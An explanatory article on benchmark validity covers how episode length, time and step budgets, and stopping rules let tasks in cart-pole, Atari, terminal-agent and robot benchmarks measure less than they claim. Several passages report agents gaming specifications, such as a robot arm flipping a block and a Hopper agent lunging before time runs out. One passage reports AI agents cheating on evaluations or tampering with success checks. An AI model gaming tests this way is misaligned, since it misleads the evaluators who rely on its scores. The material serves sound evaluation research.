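# Specification gaming in AI benchmark design: how tasks come to measure narrower skills than they advertise

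## What a benchmark task consists of and what its score claims

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, that researchers use to compare systems. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, John Pavlus writes that the way to find out what a model can do is to devise a test that gauges it. Every benchmark comes with a claim, made in its name, its paper or its leaderboard (the public ranking of systems by score), that the score measures some ability, such as repairing software or balancing. That ability is the benchmark's advertised skill.

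A benchmark can measure a narrower skill than it advertises even when no one cheats. A task may end before the hard part begins, or run in a world so predictable that the agent (the system under test) never has to react to anything. This problem overlaps with specification gaming, which means meeting the literal success condition of a task without doing what its designer intended. Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. That field also has the most exact vocabulary for the parts of a task.

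### The parts of a task

Cart-pole is a standard small example. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge with no motor, and the agent pushes the cart left or right along a frictionless track to keep the pole from falling. Barto, Sutton and Anderson worked on the problem in 1983. Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning tasks, includes a current version. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Cart Pole*, lists its settings.

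Each attempt, or episode, begins in a starting state. In cart-pole, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The simulator draws each starting value at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole always starts within about three degrees of vertical, on a cart that is almost still and almost in the middle of the track.

Observations are what the agent sees at each step. Here they are the same four numbers, so the agent sees everything that matters. In many other tasks it sees only some of what matters, which is called partial observability. The agent has two actions, pushing left and pushing right, always with the same force, and it must take one at every step. The rule it uses to pick an action is called its policy.

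The dynamics are the way the task's world changes in response to the agent, to chance and to other actors. Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?* gives the constants: a push of 10 newtons, a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 metre in length, and 50 steps to the second. The same masses, length and time step appear in an early program for the task that Colorado State University hosts. The equations come from Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole*. For a pole that is not yet rotating, they simplify to

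$$\alpha = \frac{M g\sin\theta - F\cos\theta}{L\left(4M/3 - m\cos^2\theta\right)}$$

where α is the pole's angular acceleration, θ its angle from vertical, F the push, g gravity, L half the pole's length, m the pole's mass, and M the mass of cart and pole together. With the pole upright, a push to the right gives α ≈ −14.6 radians per second squared, so the pole tips sharply to the left. The simulator then moves time forward by 0.02 seconds, adding velocity × 0.02 to position and acceleration × 0.02 to velocity, and repeats. An agent that starts with the pole perfectly upright and only ever pushes right loses it on the ninth step, in under a fifth of a second. The equations contain no random term. After the random start, the same pushes always produce the same motion.

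Episode length is how long an attempt lasts or may last, and the stopping rule is the condition that ends it. A cart-pole episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° either way, when the cart gets more than 2.4 metres from the centre, or after 500 steps, which is ten seconds. The older version, CartPole-v0, had a limit of 200 steps, or four seconds.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls an ending "termination" if it depends on the state, such as a fallen pole, and "truncation" if a time limit imposes it. The paper illustrates the difference with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a driver loses nothing by crossing it on a path that leads into a wall, because the crash never happens. If the finish line truncates the episode, the learning algorithm also counts what the driver could have earned afterwards, so the driver learns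 to finish in a state from which it could keep racing, though it earns slightly less within the laps that count. Towers and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical model of such tasks has no ending, and that designers add one because experiments have to stop. The time limit is therefore as much a convenience as a design choice, and it is often set outside the simulated world. In older cart-pole code copyrighted by Google (2020), for example, a comment beside the 200-step limit reads "not really", because the limit applies only when a separate function sets up the task.

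Researchers did not always cap the length of an attempt. In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987), an early study of neural networks on this task, a trial continued until the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. The only step limit was a budget of 500,000 steps for a whole training run. The better of Anderson's two networks averaged 120,000 steps per trial, 240 times the present limit. What counts as a full-length success has changed a great deal since then, although the physics has hardly changed.

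The success check turns the result of an attempt into a pass, a fail or a score. Cart-pole gives one point for every step, including the last, so the score is the number of steps the attempt lasts. A pole that sways to 11° and back scores as much as one that stands still. Anderson explicitly stated that any path that stays out of the failure regions is acceptable.

Finally, the score averages results across trials. The Farama Foundation registers a threshold of 475 points for the current version of CartPole and 195 for the old one, and the older code counted the task as solved at a mean of 195 over 100 consecutive trials. An agent whose pole falls at step 195 in every trial meets that standard. So does an agent that lasts the full 200 steps in 97 trials and drops the pole after 34 steps in the other three, for a mean of 195.02. Their scores are nearly identical, although only the second agent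 ever keeps the pole up to the 200-step limit.

Tasks for a language model that uses tools have the same parts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults that users have reported in real software. The starting state is a copy of the code with the fault in it. The agent reads files and the output of commands, and it acts by running commands and editing. Its attempt ends when it submits a repair or uses up its allowance, and the success check is a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. The harness is the software around the model that runs this process. The trace is the full record of what the agent saw and did, along with the score.

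### From the score to the skill

People who treat a benchmark score as a measure of a skill infer that an agent has the skill because it passed. This inference is sound only if agents without the skill fail. Showing that agents with the skill pass does not help justify it, although that is usually easier to demonstrate.

How strongly a pass indicates skill depends on how often unskilled agents also pass, and benchmark designers may never have tested such agents. Suppose half of the agents entering a benchmark have the skill, and 95% of those pass. If 5% of the unskilled agents also pass, an agent that passes has a 95% chance of having the skill. If 90% of the unskilled agents pass, that chance drops to 51%, barely above the initial 50%, even though the skilled agents behaved identically in both cases.

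Anderson ran one such group. Choosing pushes at random kept the pole up for about 12 steps on average, and his weaker network kept it up for about 16. Results like these show that an agent can't get through a long trial by luck. They are much less informative about an agent with a lesser skill, such as one that steadies the pole but ignores where the cart is going. Agents "without the skill" have to include ones like that, and a random player represents them poorly.

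Zhu and colleagues split the condition into two. *Task validity* holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. *Outcome validity* holds when a passing result indicates that the agent did the task. A failure of either kind of validity can make the score too low or too high. The score is too low when a capable agent fails because the task is impossible as built, for instance because a web service it depends on is unavailable. An incapable agent may also succeed through a shortcut, which makes the score too high, and only this kind of error makes a benchmark measure less than it advertises.

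Cart-pole's outcome validity is close to the best possible, because the simulator tracks the pole's exact angle and a pole at 13° has failed. Its task validity is more doubtful, because an agent whose cart is drifting towards the end of the track still passes if time runs out before the cart gets there.

Task validity and outcome validity are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Some customer-service tasks in one benchmark are deliberately impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues use this agent as an example of failed task validity when they define the terms, but their findings list the same flaw under outcome validity. Both readings are defensible, because one can say either that the task did not require the skill or that the check accepted an empty result as a proper refusal. The consequence for someone reading the score is the same, but the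 designer has to decide whether to fix the task or the check.

*Construct validity* is an older and wider idea, which psychologists developed for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as how well a score supports claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper traces a path from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

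Task and outcome validity are necessary for this but do not guarantee it. If a cart-pole task has both, an agent passes if and only if it can balance this particular pole on this particular cart. Anderson described the problem as an example of unstable systems in general, among which he included two-legged walking and aiming a rocket thruster. Whether a cart-pole score is evidence about walking is a question of construct validity, and fixing the success check cannot settle it. The answer depends partly on what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon.

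Another part comes from comparing tests with each other. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on different tests of one ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). This evidence is useful, but it can miss a limitation that all the tests share. If five balancing tasks all stop after ten seconds, their scores may agree closely even though none of them shows whether an agent can balance for an hour.

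Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their tasks measure the skill they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

### Gaming a task and merely passing it

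*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of agents that met a task's literal specification but missed its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. The paper counts the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a carelessly chosen environment can cause the same problem as a carelessly chosen reward.

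This heading covers two different kinds of case. In the first, such as the Lego case, the designers posed a hard problem and the agent's search found a way around it. In the second, an ordinary solution never meets the advertised difficulty because the task does not contain it. For example, an agent that keeps a pole up for ten seconds while its cart drifts has not exploited a trick, because the task does not require it to bring the cart under control. The second kind is more neglected and is the main subject here.

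A rough way to tell desirable unexpected solutions from undesirable ones is to imagine what a conscientious person would do if they knew the stated goal and had no interest in the score. This person would stack the blocks if asked to, but might well let the cart drift if asked to keep the pole up for ten seconds. The test will not settle every case, and Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the two kinds.

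Two other faults are distinct from both. Training-data contamination means that a model was trained on the test's questions or answers, so it can recall what it was supposed to work out. Tampering means that an agent interferes with the success check or the recorded score. Either can happen even on a task that poses its advertised difficulty.

A loophole in a benchmark task matters when people read the score as a measure of a skill, which is how most people read a leaderboard. Krakovna and colleagues observe that it is unimportant whether an agent wins through a loophole when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, since the aim is to see which algorithm is better at achieving whatever objective it has. That seems right for this narrow purpose.

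The agent's motives don't matter to that reader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers implemented it. According to the full write-up, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, what counts for measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. A solution that skips the difficulty therefore damages the measurement even if the model didn't intend to cheat.

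The two cases differ in which models they favour and in what evaluators can do about them. Loophole-seeking varies between models, so it can distort a ranking; NIST notes that it effectively penalises models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. It also leaves signs, so an evaluator can remove such attempts and recompute the score. Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's past traces and found successes due to cheating in 4.8% of the logs for one internal cybersecurity benchmark and in well under 1% for two public benchmarks. These figures are all lower bounds.

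If the difficulty a task is meant to test never arises, removing bad attempts cannot correct the score, because there are none to remove. Every agent benefits, so the ranking can look orderly, and an inspector who reads the traces will find only competent work. The evaluator has to change the task and run the agents again, because the first run produced no evidence about the advertised skill.

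## Episode length: what a time limit leaves untested

Suppose an agent in the cart-pole task keeps the pole upright but lets the cart drift right at a steady 0.5 units per second. Under the Farama Foundation's limits, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre for 200 steps in the older version and 500 in the current one. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the cart moves 0.01 units per step. If it starts at the centre, it is 2.0 units out after 200 steps, and the agent gets a full score in the older version. In the current version, the same agent reaches the limit at about step 240 and fails with more than half the episode left.

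Watching the pole would not reveal that the cart is drifting, because on a frictionless track a pole behaves the same way on a cart at constant speed as on a cart at rest. An agent can therefore balance the pole while ignoring the cart's position and velocity. Just three more pushes to the right than to the left, over the whole attempt, leave the cart moving at about 0.55 units per second.

The documentation for EnvPool, another library that includes the task, lists only the step limit and the score threshold as differences between the two versions. Those numbers determine how much control of the cart the task requires. The fastest drift that passes is 2.4 units divided by the length of the attempt, which is 0.6 units per second over four seconds and 0.24 over ten. The longer version is stricter, but a cart drifting at 0.2 units per second still stays on the track for all 500 steps and would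 leave it around step 600. A slow enough drift passes under any finite limit. An evaluator who cares about the cart could record its position and speed when time runs out, which the score doesn't include.

### Atari games under three time limits

A time limit causes a different problem when agents are strong, because they all reach it and their scores converge. The standard example is the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of more than 60 Atari video games that researchers have used to compare reinforcement-learning algorithms since 2013. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) pointed out that some published work stopped each game after 5 minutes of play and other work after 30, even if the player was still alive. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to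 the time allowed. The same agent, playing equally well, scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5.

Three leading agents of the time had almost exactly the same published scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since all three agents survived the full 30 minutes and collected about as many points as that time allows. The problem grows as agents improve, because more games then end at the limit.

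To measure the effect of the time limit, the researchers trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to an earlier algorithm called DQN, and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN. They scored both agents after 5 minutes of play, after 30 minutes and with no limit. On their scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
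|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Removing the limit more than doubles the gap between the two means, from 2.8 points to 6.4. The medians hardly change, as one would expect if the limit only matters in the minority of games that an agent can survive for a long time. In those games, a five-minute limit can't distinguish an agent that can survive indefinitely from one that can survive for six minutes. In Asteroids, for example, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none.

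The exact size of the gap is less reliable. Most games had only one training run per agent, and the result depends partly on Toromanoff and colleagues' decision to count any endless game as 200% of the record when calculating means.

There is a reasonable case for time limits. The Arcade Learning Environment's designers wanted one because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, an agent exploring at random loses many more points than it wins, so it learns not to serve. Emulator faults can also freeze a game. In BattleZone, Toromanoff and colleagues saw random play continue for more than 20 hours without earning a point or ending the game, and one such episode can spoil a whole training run. Time limits also save computing time, which matters because training one agent on all 61 games takes about a year on a single graphics processor.

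They reply that agents learn to do nothing in games like Tennis with or without a limit, while the limit distorts the scores in all the other games. The limit also makes comparison with the best human players unfair, because their records took several hours of play. They propose a protocol called SABER, which ends an episode after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total. SABER applies the same rules in training and testing and makes the games slightly unpredictable.

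This rule is more precise because it stops stalled attempts without cutting off long ones. But in Bank Heist, the agent found that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and it spent its time collecting the same bonus repeatedly. Each collection counts as a reward, so it restarts the five-minute clock. Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in four other games.

The world-record scale made earlier claims of superhuman play look premature, since the usual human baseline came from players far below record level. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, extended the records to all 57 games in common use. By then two agents, Agent57 and GDI-H3, averaged 126% and 154% of the record. Fan still judged agents far from superhuman overall. A few games can dominate a mean, and Agent57 had trained on 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous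 play. Much of the field's attention has since moved to language-model agents, which are limited by turns and tokens instead of minutes of play.

### Whether the limit belongs to the task

A time limit is not always a defect. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two uses that look identical in code. In the first, the agent must do as well as it can within a fixed period, so the limit is part of the task. In the second, the task has no natural end, and researchers interrupt it only during training so that the agent sees a wider variety of starting situations.

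When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this with a small example. The agent starts in a safe place where it can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at once earns −8 in total, never jumping earns 0, and waiting nine steps and then jumping earns 1. An agent that can't see the time can't follow the last plan, because the tenth step looks the same to it as the first.

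Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, $\hat v$, of the reward still to come from each state. After a step that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target $y$. If the limit is part of the task, the estimate has to take the remaining time as an input, and the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

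where $T$ is the limit, $t$ the current step and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. If the limit exists only for training, the target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.} \end{cases}$$

In the second formula the algorithm counts rewards that the interruption prevented it from seeing.

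The choice produces very different behaviour. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a 300-step limit and a view of the clock, the agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. The paper calls this a "photo finish", and the agent would fall if the simulation continued. This is an excellent way to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but the score is not evidence of stable hopping. An agent trained with the second formula on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

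Agents trained on short episodes can therefore still learn a lasting skill, but a score can show this only if the evaluation is long enough. Pardo and colleagues could report two hours of hopping only because they let their test episodes run that long.

Programmers often confused episodes that ended on their own with episodes cut off by a time limit. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported both with the same "done" signal. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four search results for DQN tutorials and found that only one handled time limits correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Gymnasium now reports termination and truncation separately. It also offers an add-on that shows the agent the current step, for tasks whose time limit is part of the problem.

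The library classifies cart-pole's 500-step limit as a truncation, which implies that the task is to keep the pole up indefinitely, but the score covers only the first ten seconds.

### How far ahead an agent has to look

A longer episode doesn't necessarily require more foresight. A thousand-step task in which the best action is always obvious needs less planning than a ten-step puzzle. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proposed a measure, the *effective horizon*, that separates foresight from episode length. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it judges everything beyond those steps by the results of random play.

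They define it through a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), for tasks with a fixed start and no randomness. GORP begins at the first step and tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions, following each with random actions until the episode ends. It does this $m$ times per sequence and averages the total reward. Using only these averages, it picks the best sequence and permanently keeps its first action. It then replays that action and repeats the procedure from the second step, continuing until it has a complete list of actions.

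If there are $A$ actions to choose from and the episode lasts $T$ steps, GORP uses $T^2A^km$ steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues define

$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best possible list. The cost is then $T^2A^H$. As a constructed example, take a 50-step task with three actions, where looking one step ahead is enough and GORP needs 27 repetitions. Then $H = 1 + \log_3 27 = 4$, and GORP needs 202,500 steps. An algorithm that may have to try almost every sequence faces a worst case of about $10^{25}$ steps.

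Real tasks can be nearly as forgiving. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solve this task in under 1.5 million training steps. Delaying rewards doesn't necessarily raise the effective horizon. If every good action adds to a reward given at the end, random play after a good action still earns more on average than random play after a bad one, so one step of search is enough to find the good action. The effective horizon approaches the full length of the episode when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward.

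Laidlaw and colleagues tested how common easy cases are by mapping every state of 155 tasks built from Atari games, procedurally generated games and small grid worlds. They calculated the value of each action if all later actions were random, then checked whether always taking the highest-valued action was optimal. It was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks (67%). The share was 84% among the 95 tasks that PPO solved within five million steps and 40% among the other 60.

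The count is weak evidence about complete Atari games, because the 155 tasks last between 10 and 200 steps and the researchers shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. On deterministic versions of seven full-length games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and at least one of them in three more. This suggests that the pattern extends to longer play, but doesn't establish how far. The effective horizon also measures how hard a task is to learn by trial and error, so it can fall when a designer adds intermediate rewards, even though the best way to play stays the same. A low effective horizon is a warning that a task's length may add little difficulty, but playing the task well may still require foresight.

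Determinism could also explain the result, since GORP only memorises a list of actions. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues checked this in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) by adding randomness to the same 155 tasks. In more than half, acting on the random player's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. A memorised list no longer works in those tasks, because the agent has to react to where it is, but deep planning is still unnecessary.

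### Length in human time

Step counts are a poor way to compare tasks for language-model agents, because one command can replace a hundred others. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, instead defines a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for this horizon since 2019, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

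To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes, and there are fewer and fewer tasks that strong models fail. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the measured length for the best models is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. Other benchmarks can't easily supply the missing tasks because the method needs human completion times, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls for more benchmarks to report them.

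Human time is easier to interpret than a step count, but it doesn't distinguish many short, independent tasks from one long task in which each step depends on the last. A clerk who takes one minute to correct each of 600 independent records needs ten hours, while an agent could do the whole job with one short script. Repairing a server might also take ten hours, but if each fix exposes the next fault, the repairs have to be done in sequence. A time horizon alone doesn't show which of these two kinds of work a model can do.

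### Many steps, few of them dependent

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built a test for exactly this difference. They examined tasks in which an agent works through a computer terminal, typing commands and reading the output. Each exchange is one turn, and an agent may send many commands in a turn. A task's *work* is the number of operations needed by someone who already knows the state of the machine. Its *depth* is the number of turns that have to happen in sequence, because the agent can't choose the next commands until it has read the result of the previous ones. Formally,

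$$D^* = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal E}\ n_\pi(e)$$

where $n_\pi(e)$ is the number of turns that strategy $\pi$ needs from starting state $e$, and $\mathcal E$ contains all the starting states that the instructions leave open, such as different software versions or file contents. Depth is thus the fewest turns that are enough whichever of these states the agent turns out to face.

Nobody can compute the least interaction a real task needs, so Huang and colleagues estimated it with time limits. They told the agent it had 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped it when the turns ran out, and recorded the smallest limit under which at least one of two models passed. In Atari a short limit concealed what agents could do, but here it shows how little interaction a task needs.

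The study sampled 734 tasks from six existing collections, four of which consist of tasks generated by programs or language models. Of the 296 generated tasks that the study's main model could solve, 94% passed within three turns. In two of the collections, nearly nine in ten passed in a single turn, meaning the agent wrote all its commands before reading any output. One of the two is TMax, whose developers had reported an average of 16.3 turns per task. That average reflected how models tend to work without pressure to finish quickly. Tasks that people had written or reviewed did not need many more turns. Of the 105 that were solved, 11 needed five or more.

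Deeper tasks also tended to be harder. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection of human-written tasks, depth had a rank correlation of −0.49 with other models' pass rates after correction for the amount of work. Across both human-curated collections, the number of turns a model took without a limit had no clear relation to pass rates once depth was accounted for.

Two features of the method lower the estimates. The results cover only solved tasks, and the main model failed 314 of the 610 generated tasks in the sample, some of which may require sustained interaction. A model can also guess a configuration correctly and finish in one turn, where a careful engineer would inspect the system first. The audit therefore shows only that these tasks can be passed without sustained interaction, but that matters to anyone who treats a pass as evidence of it.

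Benchmark designers can build deep tasks. Huang and colleagues had an agent write 105 new tasks inside real software. The agent carried out each stage before writing the next, so later stages depended on what earlier ones had changed. Of the 54 tasks their main model solved, 44 needed a limit of at least 40 turns. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47% of attempts.

Joining tasks together is a cheaper way to make them long. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of actions that completes it, so an agent that fumbles a simple job for 50 actions has not done a long task. They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps between existing ones. Breadth extension combines $s$ independent tasks into one, with a total length of

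$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the overhead of switching between them and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. The overhead can be a genuine test of memory and attention, and Wang and colleagues argue that real work often involves several goals at once. If it is small, though, the long task is mostly a bundle of short ones.

Success rates fall as episodes get longer, whether or not the task requires long-range planning. An agent that completes each of 20 unrelated short tasks 95% of the time completes all 20 only 36% of the time, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark tests long-range planning. It may be testing reliability, which is a valuable but different skill.

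The structure of a task sometimes shows the shortest episode in which an agent could solve it, without an experiment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses interactive benchmarks that include DeepCoder and InterCode-SQL. Each turn in these two is a complete code submission, so an agent can in principle solve every task in one turn, and later turns are extra chances. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid, so it cannot succeed if its budget allows fewer moves than the shortest path requires.

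The length of an actual run can mislead in the opposite direction, because failure takes time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since a task that requires twenty operations can take eighty if the agent makes repeated errors. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) tested methods for detecting faulty demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a bowl to a plate. Good demonstrations stopped at about 325 steps, while those where the arm dropped the bowl ran to the 500-step limit. Several methods separated the two groups perfectly. When Bedi cut all demonstrations to 324 steps, one of these methods fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.44, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, because it had been detecting whether a run reached the time limit.

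### Step, token and time budgets

Language-model agents also work under limits, usually called budgets, which evaluators set in turns, tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or minutes. These limits vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists published limits of 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 1 million for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and it allows up to 30 million per attempt in its own runs of one software benchmark. Some benchmarks state no token limit, so the paper estimates one from the published limit on time or turns.

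A step limit can change which system looks best. In *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps increased overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed the order of the systems. Scores on tasks that involved the camera rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with jointed objects hardly changed. Both rankings are correct, but they measure performance under different limits.

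Whether an agent benefits from extra actions depends on why it ran out. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave agents either 20 or 40 actions for computer tasks that people solved in about 10, and never more than 18. Claude Opus 5 almost never reached the lower limit and gained only 1.8 points from the higher one. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the 20-action limit in 89.2% of rounds. Doubling the limit raised its pass rate from 3% to 13%, but it still ran out of actions in 44.1% of rounds, often because it reread files or repeated commands. The lower limit hid some of this model's ability, but most of its failures had other causes.

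A simple way to check whether a limit is holding agents back is to raise it until scores stop improving. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research workflows, success rose when agents could make 10 tool calls instead of 5, and barely changed at 15. The remaining failures came from poor use of evidence. A plateau shows only that current agents gain nothing from more steps, and a better agent might. The limit still matters on much longer tasks. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) average 89 minutes and 9.8 million tokens, and agents often run out of time after completing part of the job.

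A stable score can hide a change in behaviour. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) took questions on which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had searched its memory exactly twice and reran them with a looser step limit. The model's success rate rose by only 1.7 points, but it largely replaced quick mistakes with long searches. Judged against a budget of two searches, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 9.6%, while attempts that went over the budget rose from none to 37.7%.

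A short time limit can also be part of what a test is meant to measure. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds per problem because its designers regard producing a quick first model and improving it over several rounds as different capabilities. This is Pardo and colleagues' first case, in which the limit is part of the task and the agent should be told about it. Evaluators don't always do so. The SceneActBench curve comes from scoring saved checkpoints of longer runs, so it shows what agents had finished by step 10 when they were not planning to stop there. Huang and colleagues told their agents the limit in advance, and the agents packed their commands into fewer turns. An agent that would work faster if told the deadline can therefore fail when scored at a checkpoint but pass when it knows the limit from the start.

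## Stopping rules: when an attempt ends and who ends it

A time limit ends an attempt regardless of what the agent has achieved. A task also needs a rule for deciding when an attempt has succeeded, and designers mostly choose one of four. An attempt can count as a success if the goal holds at any step, at the last step, for some number of steps in a row, or when the agent declares itself finished.

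Suppose a robot has ten steps to put a cup in a target zone. The cup is in the zone at steps 4, 5 and 10, and the robot never declares itself finished. Perhaps the arm overshot the zone and happened to be swinging back through it when time ran out.

| Rule | Verdict on this attempt | What an agent can pass without |
|---|---|---|
| Goal holds at any step | Pass, at step 4 | Holding the state, recognising completion |
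| Goal holds at the last step | Pass, at step 10 | Recognising completion, and holding the state if the agent arrives late |
| Goal holds for three steps in a row | Fail, since the longest run is two | Recognising completion |
| Agent declares itself finished while the goal holds | Fail, since it never declares | Holding the state |

The last-step rule penalises a robot that places the cup and then knocks it away, but it gives a cup that slides into the zone at step 10 the same score as one that has stood there since step 4. Under the declaration rule, an agent that declares at step 4 passes even if the cup is still moving. To test whether an agent can both recognise that it has finished and leave the cup in place, a designer could require the goal to hold for a while after the declaration.

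A count of consecutive steps means little without the length of each step. On a robot that takes 20 control steps a second, three steps last 0.15 seconds, and a falling cup can easily be in the right place for that long.

Many benchmarks that use the any-step rule also end the attempt at the first success. In the cup example, the record would then stop at step 4, and nobody could rescore the attempt under a stricter rule because steps 5 to 10 never happened.

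### Robot benchmarks that stop at the first success

The any-step rule is common in current tests of robot manipulation. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, which all end an episode at the first state that passes the success check. *ManipScope* (2026) records a success when the success conditions hold during execution. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning from video, explicitly counts momentary successes, such as briefly lifting an object, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on robots that learn by trial and error.

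Other designers judge success only at the end of an attempt. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), where a robot hand learns from one human video, all of a task's conditions must hold when the attempt finishes. For a grasping task, the object must end within 7 cm of its target, and the hand must have let go.

An any-step rule is reasonable when the instruction names an event that only has to happen once, such as ringing a bell, but it works poorly when the instruction names a lasting result. Song and colleagues show the original check accepting a stack of three blocks that is already toppling. Their repaired check, which requires the conditions to hold for one second, rejects the stack.

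They then scored the same attempts by released robot policies with both the original and repaired checks. The results differed on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. That figure reflects all the repairs, including corrections to what the checks measure and which conditions they apply, so it doesn't show the effect of the one-second requirement alone. The repairs do not seem to make the tasks unreasonably hard, since 1,233 demonstrations by the benchmarks' own scripted experts passed the repaired checks.

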